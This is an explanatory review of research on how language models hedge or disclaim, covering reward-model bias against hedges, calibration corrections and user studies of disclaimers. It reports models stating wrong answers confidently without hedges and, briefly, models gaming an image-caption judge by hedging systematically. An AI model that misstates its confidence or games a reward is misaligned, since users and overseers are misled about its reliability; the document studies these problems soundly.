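That warning has become less specific over time. When ChatGPT was still a "research preview", it opened with a notice that it might "occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information" and produce offensive or biased content, and that it was "not intended to give advice" (reproduced in Appendix 2 of a 2023 study). By May 2023, the warning on every page was "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

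Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called the warning that ChatGPT could be wrong about people, places or facts clearly inadequate. A lawyer had recently submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and many people had replied that the lawyer should have read the warning. Willison thought there was much more to know about ChatGPT's errors than one sentence could convey. The current warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", omits people, places and facts, but little was lost because those three words cover nearly everything a user might ask about.

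Some companies have started to remove these warnings. Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot drops AI can make mistakes alert by default* (2025) reported that Microsoft would hide the warning in its workplace assistant because business customers found it annoying, though they could turn it back on. This makes no difference under the information test, because a warning that appears on every answer or on none has an AUROC of 0.5.

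### Hedges on particular claims

A hedge can be more informative than a general disclaimer, because a model can put it on one claim and leave it off another. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often models do this without being asked. They gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They instructed the models only to answer accurately and concisely.

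Every question came in two versions, a complete one, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and one that left out the subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?". The sensible response to the second is to ask which chief. The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer for about a third of the incomplete questions. Of their answers to the rest, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

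Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. The last column below applies the formula for a warning that is either present or absent.

| Questions | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
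| Complete | 22.3% | 8.2% | 0.57 |
| Incomplete | 27.3% | 16.4% | 0.55 |
| All | 24.7% | 11.1% | 0.57 |

(Sadi and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.56. Their figure also separates plain statements from emphatic ones, such as those with "definitely".)

Someone who checked only the hedged answers would check about 17% of all the answers and find about 25% of the errors. Checking the same number of answers at random would find about 17% of the errors. The hedges help, but a user who relied on them would miss about three quarters of the errors.

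The incomplete questions are the clearest evidence that something is wrong with the wording of the answers. A model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the user means is guessing, and the missing information is obvious from the question. Yet wrong answers to incomplete questions were hedged only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated which person or thing the model had assumed.

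The 75.3% depends on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" errors had a mild hedge. The two raters also agreed poorly on this at first, and agreed completely only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedging. None of the five models was a leading commercial one.

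In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) tested some commercial models on questions about magnetic resonance imaging. Without answer options, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 60% right and Llama 3.3 70B got 37%, so there were many errors that hedges could have flagged. But across 5,460 free-text answers from the four models, hedging words did not predict which answers were wrong (AUROC about 0.50). This was a supplementary analysis, and another language model graded the answers, somewhat too strictly. Still, the result suggests that the weak signal in Sadi and colleagues' study is not limited to open models.

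Well-placed hedges would be useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that acceptance of wrong turns in a shared task fell from 59% to 34% when the researchers hedged exactly those turns.

### Whether hedges track internal confidence

A hedge can fail to mark errors for two reasons. The model may have no internal sign that it is wrong, or it may have one that its wording doesn't reflect. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the wording with a measure of the model's internal confidence instead of with whether the answer is correct.

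In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured how confident 13 models were when they used particular hedging phrases, on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for a model using "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. For every sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's confidence in it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, its value for that model and question set is 80%. They calculated a value for sentences with no hedge in the same way.

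If a phrase had a stable meaning, the model's confidence when it used the phrase on one set of questions would predict its confidence when it used the phrase on another. The table shows the average error of these predictions, first for new questions from the same set and then for questions from a different set. The last two columns show how consistently the phrases kept the same order, from least to most confident, across sets, with 1 meaning the order never changed.

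| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Order, counting "no hedge" as a phrase | Order, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 points | 21 points | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 points | 20 points | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |

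For most of these models, the order was fairly stable only because sentences without a hedge stayed in roughly the same place. The presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than its wording, and the difference between "it is likely that" and "I believe" means little.

The values of different phrases were also close together, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 100% on most question sets. Larger models used phrases more consistently, but the values of their phrases were no further apart. For most models, the same phrase also tended to accompany higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate.

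These models were prompted to use an uncertainty phrase when they were unsure. Hedges that models write without this instruction could be less consistent.

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave models the probabilities, so the task required no self-knowledge. Nine models received 100 sampled probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system and had to choose a phrase from a fixed list, running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They also had to choose a phrase for how certain the forecast itself was, which depended on how spread out the samples were.

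The researchers scored the models on whether they used stronger phrases for higher numbers. A model that described a lower probability as "likely" and a higher one as "unlikely" lost points, whatever people take those words to mean. The score also fell if a model ignored part of the list. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often fitted the numbers badly, especially for the certainty of the forecast. The subject also affected the choice, so the same numbers could get a different phrase in a forecast about cancer than in one about restaurants.

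In another version, the models received only the most likely probability and a measure of how concentrated the samples were. The subject matter then had less effect, but the fit was still poor. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the weak point is probably turning numbers into words. The nine models included GPT-5.4, but most were small, and describing someone else's forecast may differ from describing one's own doubt. Still, better self-knowledge alone might not produce better hedges.

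A model's hedges can fail to match its internal confidence even if it was never trained for conversation. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models trained only to continue text. GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, was much worse at predicting invented history than real history, so it had some internal sign of the difference. But phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps" were no more common in its continuations of the invented material. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia almost never expressed uncertainty about anything, real or invented, probably because encyclopedias seldom do. None of these models had preference training, so it can't be the only cause of the mismatch.

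Readers add another source of error. Terranova and colleagues found that speakers of different languages interpret hedges of similar intended strength differently. Italian and Hindi speakers attributed more confidence to the weakest phrases than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers attributed less to the strongest. A model that used hedges consistently in English could still mislead people when its answers are translated.

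### Topic, stakes and error

Different kinds of warning vary with different factors. Statements such as "I am not a doctor" varied mainly with the topic, the format of the question and the model's maker, though for images they also varied somewhat with clinical risk. Advice to see a doctor was more common when the stakes were higher. Hedges were weakly associated with errors in one study and not associated with them in another.

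The models Sadi and colleagues tested warned about dangers much more often than about their own mistakes. When asked 50 questions about dangers, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, they included a safety caveat in about 91% of their answers, and did so about as often when the user claimed to be a physician. They hedged only a quarter of their wrong answers to factual questions.

A warning based on the topic can still be useful if a model makes more mistakes on some topics than on others. In the same study, the models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones. Putting a warning on every specialist answer and no others would have given an AUROC of about 0.62, calculated from the published error rates, compared with 0.56 for the models' own hedges. Putting one on every answer to an incomplete question would have done about as well as the hedges.

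Some of the specialist questions were written to trip models up, and others were missing their answer options, so the rule would probably do less well in ordinary use. But accuracy also varied by topic on Radau's questions. The three commercial models got over 92% right without answer options on tissue relaxation, a standard part of imaging physics, while no model got more than 30% right on operating one manufacturer's scanners. A fixed warning on questions about those scanners would have caught many errors that the models' hedging words did not. But the warning would have been the same on every answer about them, so its AUROC would be 0.5 for a technician who asked only about those scanners.

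## How preference training rewards confident answers

Preference training is probably one of several reasons that language models state most of their wrong answers without hedging. The reward models that guide this training usually score an answer lower when it contains a hedge, even if the answer is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether reward models penalize a generic disclaimer less than a hedge on a specific claim.

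### From a rater's choice to a model's wording

Preference training starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, a rater picks the better response, and the reward model learns to give it a higher score than the rejected one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

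$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *R* is the score, *x* is the prompt, and *y*c and *y*r are the chosen and rejected responses. The function σ converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

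Raters compare whole responses, and the only feedback the reward model gets is which one they chose. If hedged responses lose slightly more often, for any reason, the model can learn to give lower scores to responses that contain "I think".

Finally, training makes the language model's higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Take two responses that are identical except for one phrase, which costs *c* points of reward. With the standard penalty, fully successful training multiplies the odds of the version with the phrase by

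$$e^{-c/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts out using the phrase in 30% of its answers, and β is 0.5. If the phrase costs 0.1 points, the model will still use it in about 26% of answers. If it costs 2 points, the model will use it in fewer than 1%. (These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach this ideal.) Even a phrase that raters mildly dislike can therefore survive, but one with a large cost nearly disappears.

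### Early evidence of a penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined finished models, a reward model and raters' choices to find the source of overconfident wording.

Researchers compared three versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One had only learned to continue text, another had also learned from examples of how to follow instructions, and the last had preference training as well. The first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", while the version with preference training did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but the chat version had both kinds of extra training, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

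Zhou and colleagues then used an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", −1.86. For the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording, the formula above predicts that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time.

The raters' choices were much more even. In the four datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters disfavoured hedges but did not favour emphasis, and in direct comparisons texts with neither did better than texts with either. This fits with how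 models usually give wrong answers, as flat statements.

The reward model seems to penalize hedging far more than the raters disliked it, but the two figures come from different kinds of text. The hedge was most of the response in the test with capital cities, while in the rated data it might be one phrase in several paragraphs.

The raters may also have chosen hedged answers less often because those answers were more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose fewer hedged answers. The analysis of the datasets did not take correctness into account, so it can't distinguish a dislike of hedges from a dislike of errors. A reward model trained on such choices could still penalise hedges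 on correct answers.

### Rewarding a high confidence score

Leng and colleagues assigned confidence scores at random to separate stated confidence from quality. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a prompt asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of the same response, ending one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3.

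The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. The random number contained no information about quality, so the models were biased towards high confidence itself. When the researchers attached a low number to the better response and a high number to the worse one, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than before.

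They tested two ways to correct this. Both change PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for the last stage of preference training. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on responses with high (*h*) and low (*l*) confidence scores attached:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\bigr) + \log \sigma\bigl(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

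The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on chosen responses, and low above high on rejected ones. (The prompt is left out of the formula for brevity.)

The other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence *s* from the response, scores the remaining text as *r̂*, and compares that with *r̄*, a running average of recent scores:

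$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

High confidence now raises the reward only when the response scores above the running average. Suppose that average is 1. A good response that scores 3 without its confidence statement gets 4.6 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.8 if it stated 20%. A poor response that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%.

Neither method needs an answer key, which makes them easy to use, but they train a model to be confident in responses that raters would like, and raters' preferences only partly match correctness. PPO-C also doesn't reward a precise figure, because its reward is linear in the stated confidence *s*. A model does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. A Brier penalty, by contrast, is smallest on average when a model states its true probability of being right.

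The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model when it answers without written reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: share right | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 |
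| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 |

Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harmful to calibration, but in their Llama results it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six sets of questions and two styles of prompt. Plots for CommonsenseQA show the model's stated confidence moving towards the top of the scale after preference training. But accuracy also rose, so sounding surer did not always mean being more overconfident.

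The third row is better evidence of harm. Training used the same reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could affect the scores the language model learned to give. ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve Llama comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC fell to 0.511, barely above chance.

Both corrections reduced ECE without much loss of quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the model got 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. But AUROC stayed below 0.6 in every row, so the corrections mostly lowered the model's confidence without making it much better at finding its own errors. A similar change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, also reduced ECE.

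### The bias in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with written hedges. They started from how a good reward model should rank a correct answer (*C*), an incorrect one (*I*), and the same answers with an expression of uncertainty (*C+U* and *I+U*):

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

This is the same order that OpenAI's Model Spec gives for its own models. Under this ranking, a model should hedge when it is sufficiently unsure. Let *a* be the reward it loses by hedging a correct answer and *d* the reward it gains by hedging an incorrect one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, hedging pays when

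$$(1-p)\,d > p\,a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{d}{a+d}$$

If *a* is 1 and *d* is 3, for example, the model should hedge any answer it is less than 75% sure of. But if the reward model also scores the direct version of an incorrect answer higher than the hedged version, *d* is negative and hedging lowers the expected reward no matter how unsure the model is.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions from four benchmarks, comparing answers phrased as "The answer is..." with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". In 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the direct version of a wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged version. Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models rank it above an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average.

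| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge | Same, after correction | Wrong answers on MMLU: hedged version scores higher | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 37.6% | 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 2.9% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 6.1% | 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 28.3% | 80.4% |
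| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 2.4% | 47.1% |

The model in the top row is the one Zhou and colleagues tested. It lost the least accuracy, but it was already close to chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so it had little accuracy to lose. Skywork-Llama-8B lost 27 points even though it led a major reward-model leaderboard when it was tested, so better reward models still have the bias.

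The correction works on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. The researchers ran each reward model on answers with and without the hedge, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging. For a new response with activations **h**, they subtracted the part that lies along this direction **p** (scaled to length 1):

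$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The correction nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy, and the reward models' overall accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer general test, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still responded to hedges, but Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference for directness now depended much more on whether it ranked the right answer first. On MMLU questions where it already did, it preferred the direct version of that answer 69.6% of the time, down from 99.8%. Where it ranked the right answer too low, it preferred the direct version 49.7% of the time, down from 98.7%.

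Fein and colleagues also tried removing the directions for stated confidence (low, medium or high). For Skywork-Qwen-8B, this raised the correlation between the confidence level the model rewarded and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because those directions also contained useful information. A weaker correction avoided this drop.

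The researchers tested only one wording of the hedge, on questions with short, checkable answers. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how much more such a model would hedge and whether it would hedge the right claims.

### When hedging raises the reward

Not all preference data favors confident answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated responses about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and similar phrases occurred 381 times in preferred responses and 206 times in rejected ones. Training a language model on these ratings would tend to reward hedging.

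Some developers have had to discourage hedging because models can hedge systematically to get a better score from the judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, gives each caption an allowance of uncertain phrases that grows with its length. Each phrase beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases cut the reward by about 39%.

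*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system for training counselling replies that added penalties for bad habits as they appeared. One penalty was for opening an observation with a self-protective qualifier, such as "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark". According to the penalty's description, such openings make a reply feel less direct and confident without making it more careful. That may be fair criticism of empty qualifiers, but a penalty like this could also remove useful hedges if the system can't tell them apart.

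Whether preference training encourages or discourages hedging therefore depends on the rater and the task. The evidence that it discourages hedging is strongest for short factual answers.

### Overconfidence from other sources

Preference training is only one part of the training that developers do after a model has learned to continue text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after all of this later training, which it calls instruction tuning. It also tests the tuned models with and without the chat template, the hidden formatting that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns.

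The table gives average ECE on MMLU, calculated from each model's results. The researchers measured the models' confidence in all four options of each question, including the wrong ones.

| Version | ECE from the probabilities of the answer letters | ECE from stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| After instruction tuning, no chat template | 0.19 | 0.55 |
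| After instruction tuning, with chat template | 0.22 | 0.61 |

For the letter probabilities, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Instruction tuning is therefore the main cause of poor calibration by this measure, but the study can't separate the effect of preference training from that of learning to imitate example answers.

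The stated percentages were already badly calibrated before any preference training, so preference training can't have caused that miscalibration. The 0.39 is hard to interpret, though, because models that have only learned to continue text may just be bad at answering a question about their confidence. Preference training also can't explain why GPT-2 XL, which never had any, hedged no more about invented history than about real history.

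Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in either the assistant's message or the user's, then measured the model's confidence that the option was correct. Placing it in the assistant's message raised confidence by an average of 15.8 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose from a verbal scale.

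Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for each question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user and from 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, whose stated percentages rose by 11.2 points.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer freely, but here the researchers had chosen all four options for it. Asking about an answer as if the user had supplied it reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The comparison needs a chat format, so it doesn't show whether preference training creates this bias.

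Exam-style grading also rewards confident answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses may gain a point and can't lose one. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing an invented fact.

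They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Artificial Analysis's net score is the 50% case.

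This explains why a model might answer when it should decline. It explains missing hedges less convincingly, because a grader that looks only for the right date would give "probably 1586" full marks. Kalai and colleagues say they focus on what a model says and leave finer ways of expressing doubt to other work. Their argument also assumes that developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much such training and selection changes a model's answers.

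### Why generic disclaimers might survive

Training that discourages doubt should discourage both "I can make mistakes" and "probably in 1590". One possible reason models keep the first more often than the second is that a generic disclaimer lowers the reward less. It leaves the answer as direct as before, so a rater who wants a date still gets one.

The closest evidence comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. It compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for length, formatting and which model wrote each one. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of caution phrases, such as "consult a" and "it is important to note", went with a change of only 0.05 points in the rating. The same increase in phrases such as "as an AI" and "I cannot provide" went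 with a drop of 2.14 points.

These ratings fit the change in medical answers, where models mostly dropped "I am not a doctor" but kept the advice to see one. People marked down phrases resembling the disclaimer but not those resembling the advice. This is only suggestive evidence that the ratings caused the change, because developers may have removed the disclaimers deliberately.

The word lists are also rough. The list with "as an AI" includes phrases that normally introduce a refusal, so some or all of the 2.14 points may be a penalty for not answering. The caution list includes words such as "risk" and "safety", which may be the answer's topic rather than a warning. Neither list includes "I can make mistakes", and Chen and colleagues did not measure claim-specific hedges. Their study therefore shows that some general caution is penalized little, but not that it is penalized less than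 a claim-specific hedge.

Generic disclaimers might also come from separate safety training. A developer could write example answers to medical or legal questions that include a warning, or tell raters to require one on those topics. This would teach models to add disclaimers based on the subject of the question, but not which of their claims are doubtful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers depended heavily on the topic, which is consistent with this explanation. But a model could also have learned this pattern from ordinary text, where warnings are more common on some topics than others. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the developers' training data.

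The company's warning on the page needs no such explanation, because no reward model scores it and training can't remove it.

### The missing experiment

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of preference training. It argues that raters reward fluency and helpfulness and nothing in the reward depends on truth, so models learn to sound as if they know. The argument is philosophical, and the paper reports no new measurements. The claim about truth goes too far, because raters can recognise some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model answers.

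Several reward models demonstrably penalise hedges whether or not the answer is right. Leng and colleagues' experiment shows that such a bias can carry over into the confidence percentages that small models state. It may also remove hedges from the ordinary answers of leading chatbots, but this is an inference because their developers don't publish the reward models. Only Chen and colleagues' ratings support the further inference that generic disclaimers escape the penalty.

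A direct test would score the same answer with each kind of caution. The answer about the obelisk in St Peter's Square, which gives 1590 instead of 1586, could have these versions:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | "moved it to its present position in 1590" |
| Generic disclaimer | Plain version plus "I can make mistakes, so please check anything important" |
| Neutral sentence | Plain version plus a harmless fact of the same length |
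| Hedge on the false claim | "moved it to its present position, probably in 1590" |
| Hedge on a true claim | "It is probably a single piece of red granite" |

Researchers would need hundreds of such answers, some with an error and some without, and several reward models and human raters to score them. The penalty for the disclaimer is the neutral-sentence version's score minus the disclaimer version's, so that length doesn't affect the result. The penalty for a hedge is the plain version's score minus the hedged version's.

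If disclaimers survive because they barely reduce the reward, adding one should hardly change the reward model's score, while adding a hedge should lower it a lot, even when the hedge is on the false date. If both lower the score a lot, something else must be keeping disclaimers in place, such as separate safety training. Comparing the two hedged versions would also test whether the reward model distinguishes a well-placed hedge from a misplaced one. If it does, it should score "probably in 1590" above "probably a single piece of red granite".

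Researchers could not tell from the scores alone what a model learns from them. They would have to train copies of one starting model, some with the original reward model and some with one corrected to penalize disclaimers and hedges equally. They would then count the disclaimers and hedges on right and wrong answers before and after training. If the original reward model removed hedges and left disclaimers, and the corrected one did not, the difference in penalties would be the cause. The scoring half of the experiment would be fairly easy, because the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are openly available.

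## Whether users are misled

People often accept wrong answers from language models, and they assume a model is sure when it doesn't hedge. In one experiment, a generic disclaimer helped people decide which advice to follow, but only on one of two tasks. There is somewhat better evidence that hedging individual answers helps, especially when the hedged answers are the wrong ones.

### What a warning has to achieve

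A disclaimer works if it helps people reject false claims and keep true ones. People have to notice it first, but noticing it isn't enough. Lower trust isn't enough either, because someone who trusts every claim a little less will reject true claims along with false ones.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and a reader accepts 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. The table compares two ways a warning could change which claims the reader accepts.

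| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Warning lowers trust in everything | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Warning lowers trust in false claims only | 72 | 12 | 14% |

Both warnings prevent six errors. The first also costs the reader 24 true claims, and the claims the reader still accepts are no more reliable than before. (If the reader checks the doubtful claims instead of rejecting them, the cost is time.)

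There is little direct evidence on whether people notice disclaimers. Collecting it would require eye tracking or a memory test. Many people already know the information in a disclaimer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people AI answers to medical questions. Even in the group that saw no information about uncertainty, participants said they had checked answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes. A disclaimer would have given them no new information, though it might have reminded them at a useful moment.

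Metzger and colleagues (2024) studied disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations alongside an authoritative style of writing, and Villavicencio and colleagues report that the disclaimers reduced overtrust. People might have become better at spotting bad answers or just trusted all answers less. To tell which, researchers would need to record which advice people follow and whether it was good.

### A fixed disclaimer and two alternatives

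Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had prepared, and then answered again. They could earn a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers deliberately made about half of the advice on the logic questions wrong.

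Each participant saw one of four versions of the advice:

- Plain advice gave an answer and an explanation.
- The fixed disclaimer was the same advice with a closing sentence that asked the reader to verify it, because the model might not have complete information about the reader's situation.
- Uncertainty highlighting was the plain advice with red or pink shading on words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability.
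- The implicit answer supported an answer without stating it, so the reader had to work out the last step.

The analysis leaves out cases where the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice, because there was nothing to decide. Every other case has one of four outcomes:

| | Advice was better than the first answer | Advice was no better |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed the advice | *PL* (right to follow) | *NL* (over-reliance) |
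| Participant kept the first answer | *NS* (under-reliance) | *PS* (right to refuse) |

Bo and colleagues calculate three measures from the number of cases in each cell:

$$\text{RLR} = \frac{PL}{PL+NS}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{PS}{PS+NL}, \qquad \text{ARR} = \frac{\text{RLR}}{1-\text{RSR}}$$

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is how often people follow good advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they refuse bad advice. The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. The ratio is 1 if people follow good and bad advice equally often, and higher if they can tell the two apart.

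ARR can be misleading when people follow very little advice. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice has an ARR of 2, but misses 90% of the good advice. AUROC avoids this problem. If following advice is treated as a sign that the advice is good, AUROC is the average of RLR and RSR, by the formula for a warning that is either present or absent. For this person it is 0.525, barely better than chance. The last column below is calculated this way from the results for the logic questions.

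| Version | Follows good advice (RLR) | Refuses bad advice (RSR) | ARR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.61 |

The fixed disclaimer was the only version that raised ARR by a statistically significant amount. At these rates, a person who received 100 pieces of good advice and 100 pieces of bad advice would follow 66 good and 56 bad pieces without the disclaimer, and 71 good and 44 bad ones with it. Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at refusing bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less good advice. (Those last decreases could be due to chance.)

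Half of the advice in the experiment was bad, an unusually high share that favours any version that makes people more suspicious. If a chatbot gave the better answer in 90% of disagreements, and people followed good and bad advice at the same rates as in the experiment, they would make the right decision about 64% of the time with plain advice, 70% with the disclaimer and 53% with highlighting. Highlighting beats plain advice only if less than about 56% of the advice is good.

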